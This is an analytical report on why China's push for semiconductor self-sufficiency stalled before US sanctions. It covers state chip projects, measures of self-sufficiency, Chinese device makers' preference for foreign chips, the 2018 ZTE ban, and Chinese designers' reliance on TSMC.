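# Why China's drive for semiconductor self-sufficiency stalled before US sanctions

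## China's chip plans and what they had achieved by 2018

China has been trying to build its own semiconductor industry since 1956, when state planners first listed the technology as a priority. Semiconductors, or chips, are pieces of silicon with electrical circuits on them, and phones, computers, cars and weapons depend on them. China buys more chips than any other country, largely because factories there assemble most of the world's smartphones and personal computers. *Can We Believe The Hype About China's Domestic IC Production Plans?* (2019), a note from the market research firm IC Insights, put 2018 chip sales in China at $155 billion, or 37 per cent of the world market. Factories belonging to Chinese companies made about 4 per cent of that amount.

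By 2018, the Chinese government had spent almost three decades on large projects meant to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors. The industry had grown a great deal, but it still relied on foreign firms for its most advanced chips and for most of the machines that make chips. The way companies divide up the work helps explain this dependence.

### How a chip gets made

Engineers first design the chip, using specialised software to lay out the transistors (tiny switches that do the computing) and the wiring between them. A factory, called a fab, then uses the finished design file to make many identical chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Another plant then cuts up the wafer, tests the chips and seals each good one in a package with metal contacts, so that a phone maker can attach it to a circuit board.

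In the fab, the wafer goes through the same few operations repeatedly, layer by layer. A deposition tool coats it with a very thin film. A lithography tool uses light to print a pattern in a light-sensitive coating over the film, an etching tool cuts the pattern into the film, and a cleaning tool strips off the remaining coating. Polishing machines flatten the surface dozens of times per wafer, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Inspection tools look for faults along the way. Separate companies, called toolmakers, build these machines. The largest include ASML of the Netherlands and Applied Materials of the United States, and leading Chinese toolmakers include Naura and AMEC.

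Some companies, such as Intel and Samsung, both design and make chips. Fabless companies, such as Qualcomm and Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon, design chips and pay foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC and China's SMIC, to make them. Design and manufacturing each contribute about 45 per cent of a chip's value and packaging the remaining 10, according to an industry estimate cited in the first part of *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019), a two-part history by VerWey, an analyst at the US International Trade Commission. Low wages matter most in packaging, which is why many foreign chip companies put their packaging plants in China.

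A chip designer cannot easily move from one foundry to another. Each foundry gives its customers a design kit for its own process, and a chip laid out for TSMC's 5-nanometre process would need to be mostly redesigned before Samsung could make it on its own 5-nanometre process (Lee and Kleinhans, 2021, *Mapping China's semiconductor ecosystem in global context*). Choosing a foundry therefore commits a designer for some years.

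The "5 nanometres" here is a process node, a generation of manufacturing technology. Nodes are named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre), and smaller numbers are more advanced. The most advanced chips on sale in 2018 were made on a 7-nanometre process. VerWey counts 14 nanometres and below as the leading edge at that time and anything above 65 as legacy technology. Smaller transistors fit more computing into the same space, which a phone's main processor needs but many simpler chips do not. Chips made on old nodes therefore keep selling for decades, and a country can have many busy fabs without making any main processors for phones or servers.

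Fabs also differ in yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A wafer costs roughly the same to process however many of its chips work, so a fab with a yield of 30 per cent pays three times as much for each good chip as one with 90 per cent. According to VerWey, a good yield on established technology is about 90 per cent, but an American researcher who visited a Shanghai factory in the mid-1980s found yields as low as 20 to 40 per cent, on chips that were 10 to 15 years out of date. Engineers raise yield mainly by running wafers, finding out what went wrong and adjusting the process. Economists call it learning by doing when costs fall or quality rises as a producer makes more. A fab or toolmaker that has produced little has had little chance to learn this way.

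### From Project 908 to Made in China 2025

China produced its first integrated circuit in 1965, seven years after the United States. The Cultural Revolution then halted progress, and in the early 1980s the state tried to catch up by buying equipment abroad. By 1985 its factories had bought 24 second-hand production lines for 1.3 billion yuan, but only one factory, in Wuxi, met its production targets.

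The Wuxi factory's owner, Huajing, became the centre of Project 908, the first of two big projects of the 1990s. The government gave Huajing 2 billion yuan, which VerWey converts to about $377 million, and negotiated a joint venture with the American company Lucent to transfer technology to Chinese engineers. The plant took eight years to go from idea to operation. The number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, so leading firms' chips had advanced by about four doublings by then. The plant used old equipment, and its chips were outdated when they reached the market.

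Planners applied the lesson of earlier efforts to Project 909, which began under the five-year plan for 1996 to 2000. Their chosen company, Huahong, partnered with Japan's NEC, which copied the layout of one of its existing plants and staffed the new one mainly with Japanese engineers. This saved time, and production of memory chips began on schedule, but Chinese engineers learned little as a result. When the world memory market slumped, Huahong lost 700 million yuan in 2002 alone. It changed its partner and its business soon afterwards and survives as a foundry.

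SMIC began differently, as a wholly foreign-owned company. A Taiwanese engineer who had worked at Texas Instruments founded it in Shanghai in 2000, and it started volume production in 2002. It recruited experienced ethnic Chinese engineers from the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. The state helped with a five-year tax holiday, five more years at half the normal rate, tariff exemptions and loans from state banks. SMIC became the largest and most advanced chipmaker in China and one of the five largest foundries in the world. It has also become less foreign. The second part of VerWey's *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019) records that a state fund bought 17 per cent of it in 2015 and that state officials came to hold most of the seats on its board.

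The next plan was much broader. The State Council, China's cabinet, drew up a science and technology plan for 2006 to 2020 that treated chips as a core technology. The officials' approach was to bring in foreign technology, digest it, absorb it and then innovate on top of it. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the explicit aim of self-sufficiency in semiconductors to this plan at the latest. One of the plan's "mega projects", which started in 2009, assigned research on chipmaking tools and materials to companies and institutes. According to a 2017 progress report cited by Lee and Kleinhans, Chinese suppliers had brought 16 types of fab tool to market. That is an achievement, though a tool on the market may have very few buyers.

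In June 2014 the State Council issued guidelines for the chip industry, which began the phase that was still running in 2018. They set targets for design, manufacturing, packaging, tools and materials. In *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, Tiffert lists mastering manufacturing at 16 to 14 nanometres among the goals. The guidelines also proposed a national investment fund, and the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, opened that September. It buys shares in chip companies instead of giving grants. Its largest owners were the Ministry of Finance with 36.7 per cent, the investment arm of the state-owned China Development Bank with 22.3 per cent and the state tobacco company with 11.1 per cent.

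Accounts of the Big Fund's size vary widely. VerWey gives $150 billion at one point, but also cites an industry estimate in which that figure is the goal for the Big Fund and the provincial and city funds combined. By 2017, according to that estimate, the Big Fund had secured about $21 billion and the local funds had raised more than $80 billion. Lee and Kleinhans give a similar figure for the Big Fund, whose first phase closed in 2019 with 138.7 billion yuan (a little over $20 billion), but they put the provincial funds at only about $45 billion as late as mid-2020. The lower figure may well be more accurate, since VerWey warns in the second part that local funds overlapped and inflated the value of their investments.

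The Big Fund raised $21 billion in its entire first phase. The three big memory makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, together spent more than twice that, $46.2 billion, on plant and equipment in 2018 alone, according to IC Insights. TSMC expected to pay $16 billion for one new fab in Taiwan.

Made in China 2025, the industrial plan of 2015, covered ten sectors and brought in the numbers by which most people have judged the chip programme since. China was to be 40 per cent self-sufficient in chips by 2020 and 70 per cent by 2025. A technical roadmap later that year added targets for the machines. CSIS lists these:

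- Chinese toolmakers to supply half of the process equipment for 90 to 32 nanometres before 2020
- half of the 90-nanometre lithography machines to be Chinese, also before 2020
- 30 per cent of the process equipment for 20 to 14 nanometres to be Chinese before 2025
- a Chinese immersion lithography machine, the type that prints through a film of water for finer patterns, before 2025
- a Chinese extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, the most advanced type of all, before 2030

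The lithography target for 2020 was modest in one way, since 90 nanometres was already legacy technology by VerWey's classification. The percentages are localisation rates, meaning the share of tools in Chinese fabs that comes from Chinese toolmakers, but CSIS lists them without saying how that share is measured. A lithography machine costs many times as much as a cleaning machine, so a fab full of Chinese cleaning machines could have a much higher localisation rate by number of machines than by purchase value.

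### Three measures of self-sufficiency

"Self-sufficiency" can mean at least three things in this debate, and writers often slide from one to another.

- The made-in-China share is the value of chips from fabs on the Chinese mainland, whoever owns the fabs, divided by the value of all chips bought in China.
- The Chinese-owned share has the same denominator but counts only the output of companies with headquarters in China.
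- The Chinese tool share is the value of tools from Chinese toolmakers divided by the value of all chipmaking tools bought in China. It is a localisation rate by purchase value.

IC Insights has published the two chip ratios for several years. Its own note covers 2018. Evertiq's *China falls far short of its "Made-in-China 2025" goal* reports the IC Insights figures for 2014 and 2019, and Semiconductor Digest reports those for 2010 and 2020.

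| Year | Chips bought in China | Made-in-China share | Chinese-owned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | – | 10.2% | – |
| 2014 | – | 15.1% | – |
| 2018 | $155.1 billion | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| 2019 | $124.6 billion | 15.7% | 6.1% |
| 2020 | $143.4 billion | 15.9% | 5.9% |

The gap between the last two columns is the output of foreign-owned fabs in China, chiefly those of TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Intel. In 2018 these fabs made $17.5 billion of the $24 billion worth of chips produced in China. The Chinese-owned share rose in 2019 partly because the market shrank by a fifth. If Chinese-owned fabs' output had stayed at its 2018 level of $6.5 billion, their share would still have risen to 5.2 per cent.

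Neither chip ratio takes account of where a chip was designed. A phone processor that HiSilicon designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan adds nothing to either ratio, while a Qualcomm chip that SMIC makes in Shanghai and a Chinese phone maker buys adds to both. Estimates of around 10 per cent, such as the one in American Affairs of how much of China's demand domestic suppliers can meet, probably include Chinese designers' sales regardless of where the chips were made.

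Some figures make the industry look much stronger. 赛迪智库's *2018年中国大陆集成电路进口金额同比增长19.8%* (2019), from a Chinese research institute known in English as CCID, gives the industry's 2018 revenue as 653 billion yuan, or nearly $100 billion. This total adds up the revenues of designers, fabs and packaging plants, so a chip that passes through all three in China is counted three times. Comparing it with a market of $155 billion would therefore overstate China's self-sufficiency, putting it at almost two-thirds. A chart from the consultancy PwC in VerWey's second part, which shows $57.5 billion of Chinese production against $175.5 billion of consumption in 2015, seems to use the same kind of total.

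It is unclear which of the two ratios the 40 per cent target referred to. Tiffert compares the target with both for 2020, and China fell far short on each.

Direct figures from before 2020 for Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China are hard to find, and indirect evidence gives only a range. SEMI (2019), the toolmakers' trade association, put tool sales in China in 2018 at $13.1 billion. Chinese customs recorded $11.2 billion of imported machines for making chips and similar devices that year, according to 赛迪智库. The difference, about 15 per cent of SEMI's total, is at best a rough ceiling on the Chinese share, because that total also includes testing and packaging machines, some of which are imported under other customs headings.

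According to CSET, Chinese toolmakers had 2 per cent of world sales of deposition tools in 2019, under 3 per cent of etching and cleaning tools, and almost none of lithography tools. China was buying about a fifth of the world's tools, so even if Chinese toolmakers had sold every machine at home, they would have supplied about 10 per cent of the deposition tools bought in China, less than 15 per cent of the etching and cleaning tools, and hardly any of the lithography tools. The etching and cleaning figure is also generous, because CSET counts Mattson as Chinese, though it is an American company that a Beijing investment company bought in 2016.

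CSIS calculates that Chinese toolmakers' share was 9.6 per cent by purchase value in 2023, after several years of fast growth, though it mentions another estimate of 15 per cent. A share in the low or middle single digits therefore seems the best guess for 2018.

Hwang, citing supply-chain sources in *Asian Edge*, a column in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, reports that firms based in China accounted for less than 40 per cent of the country's chipmaking tool purchases in 2018. The Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix, Intel, TSMC and other multinationals bought the rest. If Chinese toolmakers sold only to Chinese-owned fabs, their share of those fabs' spending was at least two and a half times their share of the whole market, but still small.

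### In what sense the drive had stalled

By most ordinary standards the industry was booming. In 2018, according to 赛迪智库, revenue rose by 21.5 per cent in design, 25.6 per cent in manufacturing and 16.1 per cent in packaging. HiSilicon had a 7-nanometre phone processor in mass production, which I-Connect007's *Revenue of China’s IC Design Industry Grew by Nearly 23% in 2018* describes as the first in the world. About 22 per cent of the world's packaging and testing plants were in China in 2017. SEMI (2018) expected China's fabs to have 16 per cent of world capacity by the end of 2018; VerWey, using another source, puts the share at 12 per cent. Fabs majority-owned by foreign companies had almost half of China's capacity for 300-millimetre wafers, the largest size in use.

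Chinese-owned fabs were far behind the frontier. SMIC's best process in 2017 was 28 nanometres, which TSMC had brought to market in 2011, and TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips in volume by 2018. VerWey concludes that SMIC was five to six years behind, with a tenth of TSMC's volume. A table in the same paper gives the Chinese gap in 2018 as one to two years, which is hard to reconcile with those dates. The gap had been 19 years in 1995, according to the same table, and most of the catching up was over by 2003. Chinese-owned firms had no commercial production of memory chips, although memory made up 41 per cent of the chips China bought. Chinese chipmaking tools lagged further still. Tiffert, writing some years later, judges that a fab with only Chinese tools could get no further than 90 nanometres.

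Imports kept rising too. China's trade deficit in chips went from $144 billion in 2013 to $193 billion in 2017 and $227 billion in 2018. These figures are weaker evidence that the plans failed than they seem, although people often cite them as proof. Customs officers count a chip each time it crosses the border, including chips that enter for packaging and leave again. The import bill also depends on prices, and memory chips, which had become much more expensive, accounted for about two-thirds of its rise in 2018. A country that assembles more phones will also import more chips even if its own chipmakers do well.

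The made-in-China share is better evidence, since it allows for growth in demand. It rose by five percentage points between 2010 and 2014, but by less than half a point in the four years after the Big Fund arrived. Yet the fund's managers said that capital spending in the Chinese chip industry was twice as high in 2014 to 2017 as in the four years before. Fabs take years to build and fill, so 2018 may have been too early to judge, but the share was still only 15.9 per cent in 2020, when fabs that broke ground in 2015 or 2016 should have been running. China's output was growing quickly, but its progress relative to its own demand and to the best foreign firms had stalled.

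All this happened before US sanctions, which this report dates from April 2018. That month the US Department of Commerce barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken US sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE came close to collapse before Washington lifted the ban in July. The US then added restrictions, first on particular companies and, from October 2022, on advanced chipmaking tools for China as a whole. Looser export controls, some from the Cold War, were already in force before 2018. Annual figures for 2018 and 2019 partly cover the period after the ZTE ban, but the fabs and machines behind them mostly resulted from earlier decisions.

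One explanation for the stall is that Chinese companies had good reason to buy from foreign suppliers. A Chinese phone maker competing with Apple and Samsung wanted the best chip it could get for the price, and before 2018 that chip was usually foreign. A Chinese chip designer good enough to win the order wanted the best foundry, which was in Taiwan. A Chinese foundry trying to raise its yield wanted machines that other fabs had already proved in production, and those came from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. These choices left Chinese suppliers at every step with few demanding customers. They therefore lacked the revenue to pay for research and the production experience to learn from, so the foreign product was again better when the next order came up. If this explanation is right, money for suppliers could not close the gap by itself while their customers were free to buy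 elsewhere, and Chinese suppliers should have improved faster once foreign supply became uncertain. Other accounts put more weight on a shortage of skilled engineers, badly spent subsidies or the difficulty of the technology.

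## Why China's electronics makers gave few orders to Chinese chip firms

Engineers at the company that designs a phone, computer or television decide which processor, memory and radio chips go into it. China was the world's largest chip market, but for most of the period before 2018, foreign companies chose most of the chips bought there, and engineers at Chinese companies usually chose foreign chips too.

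### Chips used in China and orders open to Chinese firms

China consumed $181 billion worth of chips in 2013, or 55.6 per cent of the world total, according to PwC's *A decade of unprecedented growth* (2014). The share reached 58.5 per cent in 2015, according to PwC's *China's semiconductor industry remains on the upswing* (2017). These figures count every chip that factories in China build into products, including chips that the factories' customers bought in other countries. PwC estimated that such chips made up 28 per cent of the 2013 total. The customers bought them mostly in Taiwan, South Korea, the Americas and Singapore, and shipped them to China. Some wanted to keep control of important parts or protect their designs. Others used toll processing, in which the customer owns the parts and pays a Chinese plant a fee to assemble them, so the plant doesn't order any chips itself.

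Foreign engineers had also selected many of the chips that factories did buy inside China. Apple, for example, decides which chips go into an iPhone, wherever the phone is assembled. PwC therefore had analysts estimate the value of the chips that engineers at the ten largest Chinese electronics makers had selected. These chips were worth $19 billion in 2013, only 10.5 per cent of China's chip consumption, up from 8.1 per cent in 2009. Lenovo, Huawei and ZTE accounted for almost four-fifths of that value. The estimate leaves out smaller Chinese makers, so the total share that Chinese makers selected was somewhat larger.

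*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of dividing up world chip sales in 2019. China had 35 per cent when chips are counted by where the device is assembled, 26 per cent by where the device maker has its headquarters, and 24 per cent by where the final user lives. The headquarters share is the best guide to who picks the chips, and it had tripled in ten years as Chinese phone brands took customers from foreign ones.

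By 2018, the demand open to Chinese chip firms was no longer small. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), a study commissioned by the US chip industry's association, put Chinese device makers' demand for chips that year at $109 billion. Chinese chip companies' sales equalled 14 per cent of this, or about $15 billion. That figure includes exports, so their sales at home were slightly lower.

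The same $15 billion is just under 10 per cent of the $155 billion Chinese market that IC Insights reported for 2018. This fits the estimate VerWey cited in 2019 that foreign companies supplied roughly 90 per cent of China's chip consumption. Chinese industry totals are higher. SEMI put the 2017 revenue of chip designers in China at $31.9 billion, which would be almost 30 per cent of the device makers' needs, although such totals can include the local operations of foreign firms. On either count, Chinese device makers bought most of their chips from foreign companies.

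The ten largest chip suppliers to the Chinese market in 2013 were all foreign, and Intel alone had 13.8 per cent of the market, according to PwC. The list had hardly changed over the previous decade, with only 14 companies appearing in the top ten since 2003. Processors and memory, the most valuable types of chip, still came from abroad when TrendForce (2017), a Taiwanese market research firm, reviewed the industry.

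### Assembly for export and the end of tariffs

Much of China's electronics industry began as an extension of Taiwan's. The technology analyst Dan Wang told The Wire China, an online magazine, that Taiwanese companies assembling personal computers in China for foreign brands in the early 2000s had little interest in chips that were clearly worse than the ones they already used. The brands sold these computers in the United States and Europe, where their rivals used the same Intel processors. By 2018 China was making about 90 per cent of the world's smartphones and 65 per cent of its personal computers, according to estimates in VerWey, though foreign companies still ran some of the factories.

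Governments can tax imported parts to encourage local factories to use local ones. China gave up this option for chips when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001 and, as part of the terms, accepted the Information Technology Agreement. Signatories to this 1996 deal charge no tariffs on chips, computers, telecoms equipment and related goods. China had removed its tariffs on the listed goods by the start of 2005. A 2015 expansion of the agreement added some newer types of chip that combine several components.

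Exporters had enjoyed similar terms for much longer. Under China's rules for processing trade, a factory could import parts free of tariffs and value added tax if it exported the finished goods. A tariff on chips would therefore have protected Chinese suppliers only for chips used in goods sold within China.

The government also tried to favour Chinese chips through the tax system. From 2000 it refunded part of the value added tax on chips made in China, eventually cutting the effective rate from 17 per cent to 3 per cent, while imported chips were taxed at the full 17 per cent. The United States complained to the WTO in March 2004. China agreed that July to withdraw the refund and ended it in April 2005. The refund had applied to chips made in China by any company, including foreign-owned fabs, and it ended too soon to show whether a price advantage of this size would have changed what device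 makers bought.

When China retaliated against new US tariffs in 2018, it largely spared chips, which suggests that it had come to see chip tariffs as harmful to itself. The only chips it taxed were simple components such as single transistors and diodes, about 5 per cent of its chip imports from the United States, according to Varas and Varadarajan.

### Why Chinese brands bought foreign chips

The rise of Chinese brands brought few orders to Chinese chip firms, even though the engineers choosing the chips now worked in Shenzhen and Beijing. Chinese companies in highly competitive markets prefer the best technology they can get, whatever its country of origin, according to American Affairs' *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*. Wang says the same of the leading Chinese companies and adds that the best parts were mostly American.

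Price cuts do little to overcome this preference, because a chip affects the value of the whole device. Suppose a phone sells for $300 and its main processor costs $20 (both figures are invented). A Chinese processor priced 25% lower would save the phone maker $5. But if it made the phone slower or drained the battery faster, and customers would then pay only $285, the phone maker would earn $10 less on each phone. A late delivery would cost the phone maker even more, since phone models sell for only about a year. Any supplier of an inferior main chip faces this problem.

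Software made it harder for makers of personal computers to switch to Chinese processors. Microsoft Windows programs ran on the type of processor that Intel and AMD make, so a computer with a different type could not run most of the programs its owner wanted. Lenovo, which selected more chips than any other Chinese company in 2013, had almost no Chinese processors to choose from for its main product.

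Chinese device makers bought Chinese chips that were good enough. According to SEMI, Chinese designers first entered the market through low-margin consumer goods, where Chinese manufacturers dominated and could choose which chips to use. Spreadtrum, a Shanghai designer of processors for cheaper phones, had revenue of about $1 billion in 2013, up 45 per cent from 2012, according to PwC. Huawei bought many of its phone processors from its own subsidiary HiSilicon. But most of the roughly 1,380 design companies SEMI counted in 2017 had revenue of less than $1 million.

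Chinese electronics makers bought Chinese chips when they were good enough, and Spreadtrum's growth is evidence that they didn't simply look down on them. But Chinese suppliers needed orders to pay for developing better chips. Varas and colleagues estimate that developing a main chip for a top-range smartphone can cost more than $1 billion, while a simpler chip on an older process costs between $20 million and $200 million. If development costs $1 billion, a company that sells 100 million chips has to recover $10 on each, but one that sells 5 million has to recover $200. Chinese designers sold enough chips for cheap consumer goods to pay for developing simple ones, but few could finance a leading processor before they had a large customer for it.

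### Where the state created buyers

The Chinese government could not easily tell a private phone maker what to buy, but it made large purchases of its own. In 2004 the police began issuing identity cards containing a chip that stores the holder's details and sends them to a reader by radio. The orders for these chips went to Chinese designers, including CEC Huada, Shanghai Huahong and Datang. The fab built under Project 909 made many of the chips, which gave it work after it lost money on memory chips. State Grid, the national power company, also bought chips for electricity meters from a related company, Beijing Nari Smart Chip.

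These programmes supplied China with its cards and gave several designers years of steady income, but the amounts were small. Based on PwC's figures, the four designers named here had combined revenue of about $1 billion in 2013, including sales to other customers. China's chip consumption that year was about 180 times as large.

The cards, well over a billion of them, also brought fabs less work than their number suggests. Identity-card chips are small, and if 10,000 fit on a wafer, a billion need 100,000 wafers, which a fab processing 40,000 a month could make in two and a half months. A fab learns to make this one product cheaply and reliably, but the customer never asks for the next process node, because the chips do not need an advanced process and a working design can stay in use for years.

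Computers for government offices and banks were a more ambitious target. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed documents on American electronic spying and the role of US technology companies in it. Chinese officials responded by calling for "secure and controllable" technology in sensitive systems. A campaign known as "De-IOE" urged organisations to replace equipment and software from IBM, Oracle and EMC, American suppliers of servers, databases and data storage. In 2014 the banking regulator told banks that three-quarters of their information technology should be secure and controllable by 2019. It suspended the detailed rules in 2015, after protests from foreign business groups.

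Much of this effort replaced foreign computer brands with Chinese ones that still used foreign chips. A bank could replace an IBM server with one from Inspur or Huawei, but the new machine would typically contain an Intel processor, so Chinese processor designers gained no business from the sale.

Loongson, which grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Tianjin-based Phytium designed processors for these markets with years of state support, but their market shares were still very small in 2021, according to American Affairs. It describes mixed results from the government's pressure before 2018 to buy Chinese. Wang is more critical, writing that the state made ministries and state-owned companies buy obviously inferior technology. This approach had some success in solar panels and high-speed rail but failed to close the gap in chips.

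The small size of the government market was again part of the problem. If government offices had bought five million computers with Chinese processors every year, probably a generous estimate for the time, that would have equalled only 1.5 per cent of the 337 million computers China made in 2013. At that volume, a Chinese processor would have cost each office far more than an Intel one.

The offices were also undemanding customers. An official who has to buy a domestic computer for typing documents checks that it is domestic and that it works, and has no reason to push the supplier for faster machines each year. Wang contrasts this with NASA and the US Air Force, which supported the early American chip industry by paying high prices for performance. State buyers can push suppliers to improve, as demanding private customers do, but before 2018 the Chinese state mostly bought chips that were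 already easy to make.

### ZTE in 2018

Even a favoured company like ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment, had bought little from Chinese chip firms. ZTE had state-owned shareholders and its own chip design subsidiary, later called Sanechips. In 2013 ZTE's engineers selected $2.8 billion worth of chips, while the subsidiary's revenue was $249 million, according to PwC. Even if ZTE had bought everything the subsidiary sold, those chips would have met only 9 per cent of its needs.

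ZTE also had ample warning that American supplies could stop. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* (2018) describes a March 2017 settlement in which ZTE agreed to pay $1.19 billion in penalties for breaching sanctions. Under the settlement, the US suspended a seven-year ban on supplies to ZTE but could impose it if ZTE broke the terms. The US imposed the ban on 15 April 2018, when ZTE was still buying American parts in large quantities.

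US companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, according to the law firm BakerHostetler. ZTE used Qualcomm processors and modems in its phones (Fortune, 2018). Shares in Acacia and Lumentum, American makers of parts for fibre-optic networks, fell sharply after the announcement because ZTE was a customer. Less than four weeks later, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased (Meyer, 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*).

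A share of 25 to 30 per cent was enough to stop all of ZTE because a phone or a base station cannot work without its main chips, even if its other parts are available. Some of these chips had no ready substitute. Varas and Varadarajan estimate that about 27 per cent of the chips Chinese device makers needed in 2018, by value, had no established supplier outside the United States. ZTE's reliance on such chips is therefore weak evidence of whether it was willing to buy Chinese ones. It could have looked elsewhere for the other chips, but the established alternatives were often South Korean, Taiwanese or European.

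The ban also hurt ZTE's Chinese chip subsidiary, Sanechips, whose revenue fell by nearly 20 per cent in 2018. I-Connect007 attributes the fall to the ban. ZTE could not ship equipment without the American parts it required, so it needed fewer of the Chinese chips that went into the same equipment.

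## Why Chinese chip designers had their chips made in Taiwan

Fabless designers choose a foundry for each chip, and the leading Chinese designers chose TSMC in Taiwan for their most advanced ones. A Chinese phone maker could therefore buy from a Chinese designer without bringing any work to a Chinese fab.

### How designers reached the frontier without a Chinese fab

TSMC opened in 1987 as the first company to make only chips designed by other firms. It promised never to sell chips of its own, so customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor. Customers also share the cost of the fabs through the prices they pay. TSMC spent $14.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2019, far more than any Chinese designer could have afforded, but its *Company Profile* lists 499 customers and 10,761 products for that year. About a quarter of the customers were based in China, according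 to Semiconductor Digest (2020).

Before the sanctions, Chinese designers were free to use the most advanced processes at the big Taiwanese foundries, according to a blog post by Cadence, an American supplier of chip-design software. In the same post, the head of SEMI's China office said he had started asking local governments not to build more fabs. China had 24 under construction, and he thought it should invest more in design first, so that the fabs would have chips to make.

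HiSilicon got further with TSMC's help than any other Chinese designer. In September 2014, TSMC announced that it had made a working 16-nanometre networking processor for HiSilicon, the first such chip from any foundry (TSMC, 2014). The process used FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that leaks less current. Compared with TSMC's 28-nanometre process, it fitted twice as many circuits into the same area, and its chips ran more than 40 per cent faster on the same power. SMIC first earned revenue from a comparable 14-nanometre process five years later, in the last quarter of 2019.

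According to Daniel Diao, a HiSilicon research director cited in *Collaboration let HiSilicon accelerate 16nm finFET plans* (Edwards, 2015), the company had planned to make a test chip and a pilot chip at 28 nanometres and then do the same at 16, but it had too few engineers for four projects and merged them into two. He said the 16-nanometre work took almost three times the resources of the 28-nanometre work, and that HiSilicon, which had always followed other designers onto a new process, this time had nobody to follow. Working closely with TSMC and the suppliers of design software, he said, mattered most in overcoming these difficulties. He was speaking at a supplier's event, so some of this may be politeness, but HiSilicon could not have got the same help in China, where no foundry had such a process.

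### Why TSMC was the better choice

TSMC and SMIC were in the same business, but TSMC was much larger. The table uses TSMC's filing to US regulators, TSMC's *2019 Annual Report* (2020) and SMIC's *2019 Annual Report*.

| 2019 | TSMC | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $34.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Capital spending | $14.9 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Wafers, in 300-millimetre equivalents | 12.3 million (capacity) | 2.2 million (shipped) |
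| Most advanced node in volume production | 7 nm | 14 nm |
| That node's share of wafer revenue | 27% | about 1% (last quarter) |

For top-range phone processors, the process node alone ruled out SMIC, which had nothing close to 7 nanometres. Even within China, SMIC trailed TSMC, which opened a 16-nanometre fab in Nanjing in 2018, when SMIC's best process was still 28 nanometres.

Yield also favoured TSMC. Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff note in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture* that yield tends to rise the longer a process has been in production, and TSMC usually had a head start of several years. A foundry with a yield of 50 per cent, for example, would have to charge 44 per cent less per wafer than one at 90 per cent to match its price per working chip, and the customer would still need almost twice as many wafers. Foundries rarely publish their yields, so outsiders can't say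 how large the difference was between TSMC and SMIC.

Huawei needed millions of processors in time for each new phone, so it had to choose a foundry that already had the machines or was certain to install them. SMIC's managers wrote that they would move 14-nanometre equipment into a new fab "in line with customer demand". This was sensible for a company of SMIC's size, but it meant that customers had to commit before the capacity existed.

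TSMC also had more to offer designers before production began. Engineers assemble a modern chip from libraries of small standard circuits and from larger ready-made blocks, such as a processor core or a USB connection, many of which they license from other companies. Ning and colleagues point out that each library, and each physical version of a block, is made for one foundry's process at one node. Companies that sell blocks therefore have the most reason to prepare them for the foundry with the most customers. Diao said that even at TSMC, the limited supply of blocks at 16 nanometres was a key factor in deciding which HiSilicon chips could use the new process.

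The makers of design software had a similar reason to prioritize TSMC. Douglas Fuller, who studies the industry at Copenhagen Business School, told Kuo (2023) in *The State of China's Semiconductor Industry* that foundries prepare their newest processes with the three big suppliers of design software so that designs pass smoothly into production. HiSilicon's engineers already knew the resulting tools.

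A designer that wanted to leave TSMC had to redo much of its work. According to Ning and colleagues, the time and cost of turning a finished design into a layout that a fab can use grow exponentially at more advanced nodes. Moving is easier on older nodes. TechInsights' *A Tale of Two Foundries* compares two 28-nanometre versions of a HiSilicon Wi-Fi chip, one made by TSMC and a later one by HLMC, a Chinese foundry. The two had similar layouts and functions. The cost of redesign therefore explains why designers stayed with TSMC when they had no pressing reason to leave, but it did not make leaving impossible.

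### Where Chinese designers' money went

Chinese customers accounted for 9 per cent of TSMC's sales in 2016, 11 per cent in 2017, 17 per cent in 2018 and 20 per cent in 2019. TSMC mostly assigns sales by the location of a customer's headquarters, so these figures exclude the processors it makes for iPhones that Chinese factories assemble.

IC Insights' *China Forecast to Represent 22% of the Foundry Market in 2020* (2020) puts foundry sales in China at $11.8 billion in 2019, counting only companies that do nothing but foundry work, which excludes Samsung. TSMC's sales there were $6.9 billion, or 58 per cent of the total, and SMIC's were about $1.9 billion, or 16 per cent.

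IC Insights also reports that SMIC's sales in China fell by 7 per cent in 2019, while TSMC's rose by 17 per cent. Semiconductor Digest attributed the fall to slow business among SMIC's Chinese customers, but SMIC's accounts suggest that it came from a loss of licensing income. In 2018 SMIC booked $163.8 million for licensing technology to a Chinese company in which it held a stake, and it had no such income in 2019. Excluding the licence fee, its sales in China rose by almost 2 per cent, so its customers were not leaving. SMIC still lost market share, because the Chinese foundry market grew by 10 per cent.

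HiSilicon accounted for most of TSMC's growth in China. TSMC's *2019 Annual Report* lists an unnamed second-largest customer that paid it NT$152.9 billion (about $4.9 billion) in 2019, or 14 per cent of its revenue. Press reports, including Caixin Global's *Other Customers Could Fill Gap Left by Huawei, TSMC Chief Says* (2020), give the same percentage for HiSilicon. If HiSilicon was this customer, it provided almost three-quarters of TSMC's Chinese revenue in 2019, and TSMC's sales to its other Chinese customers fell by 40 per cent that year.

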